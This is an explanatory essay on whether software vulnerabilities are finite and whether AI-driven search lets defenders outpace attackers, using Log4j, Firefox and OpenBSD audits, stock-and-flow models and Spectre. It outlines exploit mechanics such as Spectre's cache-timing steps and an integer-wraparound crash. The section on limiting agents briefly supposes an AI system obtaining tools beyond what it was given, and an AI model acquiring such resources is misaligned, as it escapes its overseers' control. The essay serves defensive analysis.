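# Can the world's most dangerous vulnerabilities be found and closed faster than capable agents find new ones?

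## What it means to find and close the world's weak points

A weak point is any place, in software or outside it, where a small input can cause disproportionately large harm. A power grid may depend on one substation whose loss would black out a region. A popular program may contain one careless line of code that lets a stranger control every machine running it. People have counted weak points most carefully in software, and in 2026 they began finding them faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single release of the Firefox browser in April fixed 271 security flaws that one AI model had found. Results like this make it more pressing to know whether weak points form a finite set that defenders can find and close, or a supply that keeps growing as searchers become more capable.

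### Why not just limit the agent?

The obvious way to keep a capable agent, human or artificial, from doing great harm is to limit its resources. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, makes the case for this. Any agent with goals needs resources, and an AI agent needs computing power above all, so whoever controls those resources can influence what the agent does. This works even if the agent fears nothing, as long as it recognizes that it cannot reach its goals without resources.

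That seems right, but it limits the agent's resources rather than the harm it can do with them. Let R be the agent's resources and L the most harm anyone can cause per unit of resources. The most harm the agent can do is then roughly L × R. Capping R usefully limits harm only if L is modest, and at a weak point L is enormous.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's model to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. The run that found it cost less than $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A spending limit of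 $20,000 would look strict for most purposes, but it would not have prevented this discovery. Equipment and materials are no great barrier either. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a cyberattack takes a laptop, whereas a bioweapon takes a laboratory and a radiological weapon takes radioactive material.

Limits on a system's access to resources also need continuing enforcement, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes, because operators give the system new tools or it obtains them itself. The paper adds that extra resources do not always increase harmful influence, so the amount an agent holds is a poor guide to the damage it can do.

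*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes an older proposal to limit impact directly, by building AI systems that change the world very little whatever goal they pursue. The first difficulty is defining "little". One candidate definition describes the universe by a huge number of well-chosen variables and requires that an action barely change them. The second difficulty is leaving the system enough impact to be useful. Even a full solution would constrain only the agents whose designers adopted it.

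The alternative is to work on L by removing the weak points. Once a flaw is gone, criminals, governments and badly designed AI systems can no longer use it, and nobody has to know in advance which of them would have. (Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology would devastate civilization by default, partly reflects a worry that certain weak points cannot be removed.) The job is to list the weak points, close them, and do both faster than others find new ones. This can be combined with limits on agents. For example, Anthropic first gave its model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

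### One flaw from beginning to end

Log4j is free software that other programs use to keep a log of events. A website might use it to record the user names that people type in. In July 2013 a volunteer contributed a feature that let Log4j look up information elsewhere while writing an entry, and the maintainers accepted it. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, the feature did not guard against lookups that an attacker controlled. An attacker who could get the right text into the log could make the machine fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

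That defect was a *vulnerability*: a flaw that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid. Official definitions are often wider, and some from the US standards agency NIST also cover weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. Vulnerabilities in the narrower sense are easier to count. A *bug* is a defect of any kind, and most bugs have nothing to do with security. An *exploit* is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. One for Log4j could be as short as a line of text.

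The flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, from 2013 until November 24, 2021, when an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it. A *zero-day attack* uses such a flaw before a *patch* exists, meaning a change to the program that removes the flaw. The meaning of "zero-day" has changed over time, and CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three common meanings for "zero-day exploit" alone.

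The maintainers put their patch into Log4j's public source code on December 5 and planned to release it later. On December 9 a Chinese security company posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working exploit. Reports of attacks followed, and the maintainers rushed out the patched version on December 10. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit the flaw per second. By then the flaw had an entry, CVE-2021-44228, in the public international register of disclosed vulnerabilities, where each entry is called a *CVE*. Researchers were now looking closely at Log4j, and they found four more vulnerabilities before the end of the month.

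*Closing* a vulnerability means removing it from the systems in use, which requires making a fix, releasing it and installing it. This was slow for Log4j because nobody had a list of where it was running. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw on its own networks, and the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. That prediction has held so far. About 13% of the nearly 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025 were of versions that still had the flaw, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, and for some users of Log4j it has lasted years.

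### What gives a flaw its leverage

Most vulnerabilities would never do anyone much harm. A *high-leverage vulnerability* is one that lets an attacker cause harm far out of proportion to their resources, usually because many programs share the flawed code. This sharing increases both the attacker's reward and the defenders' work. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages, so a mistake in Log4j became a problem for all of them. The same thing happened in October 2026 with Brotli, a Google format for compressing web pages. According to The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026), many programs carry their own copy of Google's code for unpacking Brotli data, and developers had to update each copy separately.

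How much a flaw matters also depends on where it is. Nearly everything in the public cloud runs inside virtual machines, simulated computers that share real hardware, and all customers rely on the program that keeps their machines separate. Carlini and colleagues found a memory flaw in one such program, though their model could not turn it into a working exploit.

The third source of leverage is combination. How dangerous a flaw is depends on which other flaws exist, so nobody can draw up a fixed list of the most dangerous vulnerabilities by inspecting each one alone. The OpenBSD crash needed two bugs. The first was a missing check on where a range of data began, which was typically harmless by itself. The second was on a path that the program could apparently never take, because taking it required one number to be both below one limit and above a higher one. The missing check let an attacker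 supply a number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around, and both tests came out true. A reviewer who graded the bugs separately could reasonably have given both the lowest priority. In another case, the model combined four vulnerabilities to break out of a web browser's protective layers.

Leverage measures potential harm, and the actual harm may be far smaller. The Board was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure. In October 2026, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind WordPress and many other web platforms, caused similar alarm. Security researchers estimated that the flaws affected 70 percent of the internet. Yet about a week after the patches, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the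 feared mass exploitation had apparently not occurred.

### The bookkeeping

Call the vulnerabilities present in a system at a given time, found or not, its *stock*. Then:

*stock tomorrow = stock today + inflow − removals*

*Inflow* is the rate at which new vulnerabilities enter software, through new code, changes to old code and faulty fixes. In the video library FFmpeg, for example, a programmer's mistake from 2003 was harmless until a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, which went unnoticed for 16 years. Most removals are closings, but a vulnerability also disappears when someone retires or redesigns the program that contains it.

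Discovery does not appear in the identity at all. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses a close relative of it in which discovery does appear:

*change in undiscovered vulnerabilities = introduction − discovery − removal by other means*

Discovery lowers his total because he counts only flaws that nobody has found yet. A found flaw moves from that count to the list of known flaws awaiting repair, so discovery doesn't change the sum of the two. Nor should it, because a flaw that someone has found but nobody has fixed is as usable as it was before, and perhaps more so if others learn of it.

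Faghani notes that discovery eventually empties the pool of vulnerabilities if no new ones enter it, but that continued inflow can sustain the pressure long after defenders have found the early flaws. For example, if 100 vulnerabilities enter a program each year and defenders close a fifth of the stock each year, the stock settles at 500, because a fifth of 500 is 100. If defenders double their effort and close two fifths each year, the stock falls to 250 but still never reaches zero, and the same is true for any constant fraction.

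Geer (2019), in the USENIX column *Curves of Error*, roughly estimated that new code adds 40 million vulnerabilities a year. The estimate assumes 100 billion new lines of code, 40 flaws per thousand lines, and one vulnerability per hundred flaws. Geer said every term was open to argument, and a measured rate that he also cites would give 10 million instead. Either figure is far more than defenders fix in a year. But both cover all the world's new code, much of which is presumably run by few people and protects little of value. Nobody seems to have a comparable estimate for high-leverage vulnerabilities alone, which is what this question requires.

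Four rates decide how things go: inflow, discovery by defenders, discovery by attackers, and closing. The attackers' rate leaves the stock unchanged and governs how much damage the stock does. For any single flaw, defenders are in time if

*date they find it + time to close it < date an attacker has a working exploit*

Attackers can learn where to look from a fix. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the exploit in the December 9 post came from someone studying the unreleased Log4j patch. A defender's find deprives attackers of a flaw only if they would have found it too. Such *rediscovery*, in which two parties independently find the same vulnerability, may be common or rare. The *offense-defense balance* is how much attackers must invest, relative to defenders, to succeed.

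### Three claims inside the word "finite"

Mozilla's post ends confidently, claiming that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can write the patches and get them to users quickly. This argument involves three separate claims that people tend to conflate.

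The first claim is that the set of vulnerabilities is finite in principle. For a program that nobody changes, this is close to trivial, since a finite text can contain only so many errors. Murphy and Stone adopt it as a premise but note in a footnote that systems are rarely static and that even security fixes can introduce new vulnerabilities. The second claim is that a given searcher can find nearly all of the set, which depends on the searcher's skill and budget as much as on the code. The third is that defenders can close what they find in time, which depends on maintainers, release schedules and whoever installs the updates.

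A hypothetical clinic runs a booking program whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody changes the code, so it gains no new vulnerabilities beyond the ten it already contains. A careful search finds seven. The other three appear only when two rare conditions coincide, and no available tool tests that combination. The clinic can't patch even the seven, because nobody is left to write the patches. So although the number of vulnerabilities is fixed, all ten remain open to attackers. The clinic could remove them all by scrapping the program, if it can manage without it.

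Real cases come close to this. Arghire (2026) reports in *Hackers Exploit Unpatched Flaw in Defunct Idunno AntiCsrf Library* that in November 2026 attackers were taking over servers through an unpatched flaw in an abandoned open-source library. The Brotli compression library was maintained by Google, but Zorz (2026) reports in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* that a fix sat in its public source code for eight months, where any attacker could read it, before it was released to users.

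Defenders could stay ahead by checking each new piece of code before releasing it, even if new vulnerabilities kept appearing forever and their total had no limit. Carlini and colleagues expect something like this in the long run, after a transition that they think may be tumultuous.

There are three competing views. The first is that flaws are finite and a strong enough searcher can find nearly all of them. In Schneier's terms, vulnerabilities are then *sparse*, so each fix noticeably reduces the supply. The second is that they are *dense*, so fixing one leaves the supply practically unchanged. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) quotes an earlier argument that undiscovered vulnerabilities may well be "essentially unlimited in practice". People who hold the third view would rather remove whole *classes of flaw* than hunt flaws one by one. A class is a set of vulnerabilities with one shared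 cause that a single change of language, tool or design can prevent. The disagreement depends on whether the flaws in a fixed program run out, whether stronger searchers keep finding new ones, whether attackers and defenders find the same ones, and whether fixes reach users before attackers do. Whether any answer from software also holds for power grids or pathogens is a separate question.

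## The view that flaws are finite and nearly all can be found

In 2014 Americans were debating whether the National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it found to the software's makers or keep them secret and use them to break into foreign computers. It could not protect American computers while leaving foreign ones open, because both ran the same software. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier argued that the right policy depended on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are dense, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, and fixing those the Americans find will barely slow attackers down.

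Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, though some were far easier to find than others. He still wanted the government to fix almost everything it found, partly because when one person finds a flaw, someone else often finds it at about the same time.

### Buying every flaw

The security researcher Dan Geer was more optimistic. In an August 2014 speech, partly reproduced in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014), he proposed that the US government corner the world market in vulnerabilities by offering ten times any competing bid, and publish everything it bought. The high price would speed up discovery by drawing more people into the search. Publication would let software makers fix the flaws, and would ruin any foreign agency's stockpile of the same ones. Some sellers would refuse to deal with Americans, but the flaws they held could lose their value, because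 as searching became more automated, someone else was increasingly likely to find the same flaw and sell it to the US government.

Geer believed that vulnerabilities were "scarce enough for this to work". He argued that removing one flaw from six cuts the supply by a sixth, while removing one from six thousand makes no detectable difference. The government would buy far more than one, though, and Geer thought the plan would eventually succeed even if flaws were "merely numerous". The outcome depends on how fast the government buys compared with the stock of flaws and the rate at which new ones appear. Suppose there are 6,000 flaws worth buying, 500 new ones appear each year, and the government buys 2,000 a year. The stock falls by 1,500 a year and is gone in four years. If there are six million, the same program needs 4,000 years. If rival buyers pay $100,000 per flaw and the government pays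 ten times that, the program costs $2 billion a year in either case. Geer accepted that if flaws are dense, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and for the companies that had to make the repairs.

He returned to the question a year later because nobody had answered it. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested borrowing a method that biologists use to count frogs. Catch 41 frogs, mark them and put them back. A week later, catch 62 and suppose that 6 of them carry marks. If the marked share of the second catch matches the marked share of the pond, then:

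*frogs in the pond = 41 × 62 ÷ 6 ≈ 424*

(A corrected formula that Geer prefers gives 377.) For software, the two catches are two independent searches of one program, and the marked frogs in the second catch are the flaws that both searches found. A large overlap suggests that few flaws remain. But the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others almost invisible, both searches will find the obvious ones, and the estimate will be much too low.

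### Mozilla's argument

In April 2026, Mozilla declared in a post by Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, that defenders could finally find all the defects. Holley admits in the post that the industry had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate exploits. It had aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could buy them, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste one.

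Defenders searched for flaws mainly by fuzzing and by reading source code. *Fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, is productive but reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Skilled people can find what fuzzers miss by reasoning about the source code, but such people are scarce and the work is slow. Machines therefore missed some flaws that people could find, and Mozilla argues that this gap favored attackers.

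Making flaws cheaper to find helps both sides, but it helps defenders more because they have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. To use made-up numbers, suppose a browser contains 200 flaws that only an expert can find, each taking six months. An attacker then has to pay for six months of work, and a defender who wants to find them all has to pay for a hundred years. If a machine could find each flaw for $10,000, the attacker's costs would fall too, but the defender could find all 200 for $2 million, which a browser maker can afford.

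Mozilla's engineers judged Claude Mythos Preview to be as capable as the best security researchers, whose work they have spent years studying. They had found no type of flaw, at any level of complexity, that people could find but the model could not.

Mozilla doesn't expect future models to find flaws of a sort that nobody can currently comprehend. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model found, and Mozilla thinks this is because engineers built Firefox in modules so that people could reason about whether each part was correct. Firefox is "complex, but not arbitrarily complex", so its flaws should be ones that people can understand and machines can now find.

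Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI writes more code, people may no longer be able to understand it, and bugs may become more complicated as fast as the tools for finding them improve, or faster. Mozilla therefore considers it essential that people can still understand critical software. Geer had a similar worry in 2014, when colleagues told him about web applications with 20,000 variables, which only a machine could have written. He thought machine-made vulnerabilities might change his analysis, but he couldn't tell in which direction. People are still asking, for example in Lawfare, whether AI-written code has more bugs, fewer bugs or new kinds of bugs.

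### From patchy to thorough search

Mozilla was writing about one browser with a strong security team. Chauvin, a co-author of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), has made a more general argument. Until recently, attackers and defenders each searched only a small part of the world's code, because searching took so much skilled labor. Even fuzzing takes labor to set up, and it hardly reaches some kinds of code, such as network protocols. Partial search favors attackers, because they can use any flaw they find that defenders haven't also found, and two small independent searches rarely find the same flaws. AI is much easier to apply broadly, so search can become thorough for the first time, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers have none left to use.

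The argument holds at that limit, but attackers can gain before it is reached. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and both sides search equally well and independently. If each side finds 5% of the flaws, attackers find 50, of which defenders miss about 48. If each finds half, attackers find 500 and defenders miss 250 of those. At 95%, attackers are back to about 48 flaws that defenders have missed, and at 99% they have 10. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first, and leave them with fewer usable flaws than they started with only when each side finds nearly all of them. Defenders do better if they search first, or if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Chauvin thinks the latter is likely when both use the same model on the same code. He also expects a difficult transition, mainly because users install patches slowly, followed by a period in which developers catch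 most flaws before release.

Coverage may not get that high, because each new model may find subtler flaws that earlier ones missed. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If so, only 20% to 30% remain to be found, and no later model can find as many old flaws in that code.

Chauvin's main reason is that severe flaws are mostly shallow. They are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right piece of code with security in mind, though turning them into working exploits can be very hard. He includes most memory errors and *injection* flaws, in which a program mistakes an attacker's text for a command. Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities partly because nobody had ever looked for them in most of the code it examined.

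Chauvin lists three probable exceptions. The first is the *use-after-free*, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. The two steps may be far apart in the code. The second is the *race condition*, a flaw that appears only when operations happen in a particular order. The third is weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, where he is least sure how much remains to be found.

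The exceptions matter a great deal in browsers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes twelve of the recently fixed bugs, and at least five are use-after-free flaws, two of which also involve races. The selection was somewhat arbitrary, so the proportion means little. Still, one 15-year-old bug was not shallow, since it needed a careful arrangement of rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. Another needed only a web page whose table had more than 65,535 rows, enough to overflow a 16-bit number, yet fuzzers had missed it for years. AI-driven search found both, which is good news for defenders, but such bugs make the claim that severe flaws are mostly shallow a weaker basis for estimating how many are left.

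The code library curl is better evidence for this view. It is one of the world's most heavily audited programs, and its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability. This is roughly what one would expect if a thorough search finds all the flaws that such tools can detect, but it doesn't show whether there are others that none of them can detect.

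### The 95% forecast

Josh Aas works at the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for encrypted websites. In the group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (July 2026), he predicts that projects with the means and motivation will be able to use AI to cut their existing vulnerabilities drastically by the end of 2026. "Maybe by as much as 95%?" he adds. He treats the number of vulnerabilities as finite for all practical purposes, so each fix leaves one fewer. A project could in theory reach zero, but it probably couldn't know that it had.

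The question mark in his forecast is sensible, because nobody knows X. A project that has fixed 950 flaws has removed 95% of them if 50 remain and 16% if 5,000 remain, and its list of repairs is the same in both cases. Geer's frog method could help tell these cases apart if the remaining flaws are not much harder to find than the ones already fixed, but they probably are much harder.

However, Aas expects it to become trivial to attack most software whose developers lack the means or motivation to find and fix its flaws. The exceptions are a few projects built and tested so carefully that AI finds little in them. Some projects can't pay for AI audits or have too few developers to act on the results. Others can fix their own code but not the code they use from other projects, or can't get updates to users quickly. Some maintainers have other priorities or object to using AI at all. Aas proposes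 making audits cheap enough for nearly every developer, and in the meantime he points poorer projects to programs that may help.

This split matters more for high-leverage vulnerabilities than the 95% figure does. Volunteers developed Log4j, and thousands of packages depended on it. A browser maker could remove nearly all the flaws in its own code while the world's most dangerous ones remain in small, underfunded, widely used software.

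### Which steps could fail

Most of the case is empirical, including the claim that AI can find whatever people can. The exception is the near-trivial point that a fixed program has finitely many flaws. Mozilla's evidence that AI can match people concerns *kinds* of flaw, and a model that can find use-after-free flaws in general may still miss a particular one. In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more vulnerabilities in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

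Mozilla's finding that the model found nothing beyond the reach of human experts is also an empirical observation, and Mozilla's search method makes it less reassuring. The system relies on the model to build a test case that demonstrates the flaw. Engineers then rate severity largely by familiar crash symptoms, such as memory errors that a standard tool reports. An unfamiliar kind of flaw might not produce these symptoms. The system can find some flaws without obvious symptoms, including one that depended on which part of the browser should trust an image file. But people would be more likely to overlook the discoveries that would refute Mozilla's claim.

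The mix of vulnerabilities AI discovers differs from the usual one. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* attributes 50.1% of AI-discovered weaknesses to memory corruption, compared with 18.4% in the full 2026 register, and 4.2% to injection, compared with 23.0%. Both are long-known classes, and the proportions may differ because of which programs people chose to search. So far, the difference is not evidence of flaws that people cannot recognize.

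Mozilla's point about modules is partly about design principle, since modules let a person check one part at a time. But several of the published Firefox bugs arise from interactions between modules. A program with 100 modules has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Good design rules out most of these interactions, and the total is finite. But even when people can understand each module, the program can still have combinations that nobody has considered.

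Readers raised an older objection in the comments under *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015). Peter Gerdes pointed out that a bug is hard or easy to find only relative to the tools and ideas of the day, so no count made now can allow for later tools and ideas. Another reader added that new methods of attack can turn harmless features into vulnerabilities, and gave power consumption as an example. This does happen. A chip's power use seems irrelevant to security until someone works out how to read a secret key from it, and then a program that has not changed has a whole new class of known weaknesses.

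If later models find kinds of flaw that people don't recognize, the set of flaws would still be finite, but the estimates of 70% to 80% and 95% would no longer hold, because they count only the kinds that current searchers can see. Mozilla's inference from human comprehensibility would also fail. The gap that Mozilla says AI has closed would reopen between stronger and weaker models, and whoever had the stronger model could find flaws that others could not.

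Defenders would also have to rely on tools they couldn't understand. On the Linux news site LWN, a reader called rgmoore predicted "a very rough ride" in that case. fraetor (2026), in *What about the price?*, replied that Mozilla had partly addressed this, since people designed Firefox to be understandable. The worry may also be somewhat overstated because checking a flaw is usually easier than finding it. A working exploit proves that something is wrong, even to an engineer who would never have thought of it. Writing a good fix takes more understanding, though an AI system could help with that too. Defenders might still win under these conditions, but they would need to have the strongest searcher before attackers did, which good engineering in Firefox can't guarantee.

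## The view that the supply of flaws has no practical end

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, concludes that there is always another flaw to find in any modern software in use. If so, no searcher will ever finish, however capable. Spring still wants developers to remove the flaws they can, but he thinks defenders should rely mainly on patching quickly and on building systems that keep working after something goes wrong. His argument starts from two theorems about what computers cannot do.

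### What no program can check

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that counts up from one until it reaches zero never does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether that program will finish. This task is called the *halting problem*. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

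Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every question about what programs do. No checker can always decide correctly whether a program's behavior has some property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a certain password. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

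Spring treats a vulnerability as a set of states in which a program breaks its security rules. Sorting a program's states into secure and insecure would require knowing which states it reaches, and therefore whether it ever stops. No general method can determine that for every program, so none can list every program's vulnerabilities.

The theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Spring replies that a network connection gives a program an effectively endless supply of input. Even without one, the number of possible states of a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory has over eight billion digits. Cryptographers consider a secret key safe from guessing if the number of possible keys has 78 digits. Even if each kilobyte of memory were summarized in one true-or-false statement, the number of combinations would still have about a million digits.

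Nobody could check these numbers of states one at a time, but a proof often makes that unnecessary. A program that adds two 256-bit numbers has about 10^154 possible inputs, yet a short proof can cover them all. Spring accepts this, but objects that each proof covers only particular properties, and that real programs constantly exchange data with other programs that nobody has proved anything about.

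A larger problem is that "every program has more flaws" does not follow from "no method can check every program". The countdown program finishes even though the halting problem is undecidable. Spring makes this faulty inference when he writes that any system whose input format is more complex than a certain simple type has undiscovered errors in handling input. The theorems imply only that no general method could confirm that such systems have no such errors.

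They don't even imply that flaws are hard to find. If running the program on some input reveals a flaw, a searcher who tries every input will eventually find it. But the searcher can't learn this way that no flaws remain, because there is always another input to try. Aas made a similar point when he said that a project might reach zero vulnerabilities without anyone knowing. Spring doubts that statistics can help. He rejects using Geer's frog method on fuzzing results because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the two searches are not independent.

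Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, so programmers can also avoid the problem by writing only programs that they can check. In a language that allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, for instance, every program finishes. Spring himself recommends restricted languages, and says they would make it possible to eliminate all of a program's implementation flaws, though not mistakes in its design. He mentions a US military research project that used such languages, along with formal verification, in software for a working prototype helicopter, but few developers have done the same. This makes his conclusion more plausible as a forecast about the software that people actually write, but the forecast depends on habits and costs, which can change, rather than on a theorem.

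### A program with infinitely many flaws

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wanted a concrete example to go with Spring's theory. In *Vulnerability Abundance* they present the Vulnerability Factory, a 622-line C program, and prove that it has infinitely many vulnerabilities.

The program starts with eleven functions, each containing one classic flaw, such as a use-after-free. Whenever someone runs it, it reads a counter, writes a new piece of C code with five more flaws, turns that code into a separate module, and adds one to the counter. The modules differ slightly. One of the five flaws copies text into a space in memory without checking that the text fits, and this space holds 16 characters in the first module, 17 in the second, and so on. After *k* runs:

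*vulnerabilities = 11 + 5k*

It takes 199,998 runs to pass a million, and enough runs will pass any other limit.

The proof needs these flaws to count as different, so it relies on the rules for assigning CVEs. In the paper's interpretation, those rules count two flaws separately if they are in different components and someone can fix one without changing the other. For example, patching module 7 does not fix module 42. A critic might say that all the copying flaws are one repeated mistake. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that OpenSSL and LibreSSL, two closely related encryption libraries, routinely receive separate CVEs for bugs with the same structure.

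They are probably right about the rules, but this mainly shows that a count of CVEs can be a bad measure of defenders' work. The number of CVEs can grow without limit while the number of mistakes that anyone has to understand stays at sixteen. A programmer could end the supply by correcting the five templates the program uses to write its modules, or by removing the part that writes them, and could then delete the existing modules.

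The program also never contains infinitely many vulnerabilities at one time. It has 11 before the first run, 16 after it, and 21 after the next. In the bookkeeping above, the stock is always finite, but the inflow never stops. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos answer this objection by arguing that vulnerabilities belong to everything a program can do, including its future runs. That is a reasonable way to count, but it makes the result less surprising, because a company that went on writing careless code forever would also produce infinitely many vulnerabilities. The Vulnerability Factory keeps adding code to itself, so it does not contradict the near-trivial claim that an unchanging program has finitely many flaws.

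The paper concludes that the set of all software vulnerabilities is infinite, since it includes those of the Vulnerability Factory. This doesn't show how many vulnerabilities a given program has, just as the infinite number of possible misprints in books doesn't show how many are in any one book. The paper explicitly allows that people may be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-made program.

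Its remarks on exploitation matter more for high-leverage vulnerabilities. By the estimates it cites, attackers have used at most about 6% of published CVEs. At the end of 2025, the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities listed 1,484 of the more than 200,000 published CVEs. But if three or four software systems run on 90% of the world's machines, an attacker needs only one working exploit for each. A disaster therefore doesn't require an endless supply of flaws, nor would an endless supply be enough to cause one, since flaws in a program that nobody uses do no harm.

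### Sparse flaws, endless code

Graham suggested in 2016 on the blog Errata Security that the debate over whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense" had missed a third possibility, that "vulns are sparse, but code is dense." Researchers can study one important program, such as OpenSSL or the Chrome browser, until new flaws become rare, but meanwhile the rest of the world adds vulnerable code faster than anyone can repair it.

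Suppose researchers fix 2,000 flaws a year. If they concentrate on ten important programs with 1,000 flaws each, and no new flaws enter, they finish in five years. If they spread the same effort over all the world's software, and it contains 100 million flaws, they remove 0.002% of them a year. Vulnerabilities will therefore seem sparse to someone who looks only at the ten programs and dense to someone who looks at the total.

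Graham's evidence for progress on important software is mostly about price. He writes that hackers could earn $1 million for an iPhone flaw, whereas fifteen years earlier flaws in Windows were so easy to find that the National Security Agency didn't need to pay for them. High prices suggest that flaws are hard to find, but prices also rise with demand. Data on discovery are less encouraging, at least for the two web servers Rescorla studied in 2005, where the rate of discovery stayed roughly constant. Some code is also in terrible condition. One of Graham's readers quoted a US Air Force experiment that scanned three million lines of proprietary code and reported a critical vulnerability for every 70 lines, or about 43,000 in all. Geer's rough estimate for new code assumed one vulnerability of any kind per 2,500 lines. Some of the 43,000 were presumably false alarms, but even a tenth of them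 would exceed Geer's rate.

Graham's argument for an endless supply of flaws is the easiest one to accept and the least discouraging. Defenders who want their work to protect as many systems as possible need to secure only the code that many systems share, which is much smaller than the total amount of code in the world.

Nobody has a reliable list of the programs worth securing. Few people would have put Log4j on such a list next to Chrome before December 2021. A small library becomes important when enough other developers build on it, which they can do without telling its author. Graham considers flaws in internet-connected devices a poor use of researchers' time because fixing them hardly changes the total number of flaws. That may be true of one obscure camera model, but if ten million identical cameras share a flaw, an attacker who finds it can compromise all of them. So the set of programs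 worth securing can grow even if each program has few flaws.

### Flaws nobody knew to look for

Defenders could also secure all the important programs against every known kind of flaw and then learn of a new kind. A new kind became public in January 2018, when researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploits the way modern processors save time.

Fetching a value from a computer's main memory can take several hundred processor cycles. Rather than wait, the processor guesses what the program will do next and starts doing it. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) write that people had assumed this discarded work had no security implications.

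For example, a program might hold a list of 16 items and check that any requested position is on the list.

1. The attacker requests valid positions again and again, so that the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker then requests a position far beyond the end of the list, where the program keeps a secret. The length of the list is not at hand, so the processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the secret.
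3. Still guessing, the processor uses the secret to decide which entry of a second table to load. If the secret is the number 65, it loads entry 65.
4. The length arrives, and the processor discovers its mistake and discards the results. But entry 65 stays in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
5. The attacker measures how long each entry takes to read. Entry 65 is faster than the rest, so the secret is 65.

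The program was not at fault, since it checked the position correctly. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, warns that such safety checks may even make a program more vulnerable.

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, lets ordinary users submit small programs and checks that they are safe before running them. Horn (2018), of Google's security team Project Zero, submitted programs that passed this check and used them to read the kernel's memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. The check covered what the programs would officially do, but not what the processor might do while guessing. A mathematical proof that the programs were safe would have failed in the same way if it had left out the guessing and the cache.

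Chipmakers had used the features behind the attack since the 1990s, according to Communications of the ACM's *when Performance Is Pursued Above All*. Intel first responded that its chips were "operating as designed". Hackaday's *spectre and meltdown attackers always have the advantage* (2018) describes a paper from the early 1990s that warned of the danger of loading data into the cache across security boundaries. Nobody turned the idea into a working attack for more than twenty years.

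Then several people found the flaws at about the same time. Horn discovered them in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018), and told Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1. Kocher's group found Spectre independently. Two teams besides Horn found Meltdown, a related flaw that lets ordinary programs read the operating system's memory and that potentially affected almost every Intel processor made since 1995.

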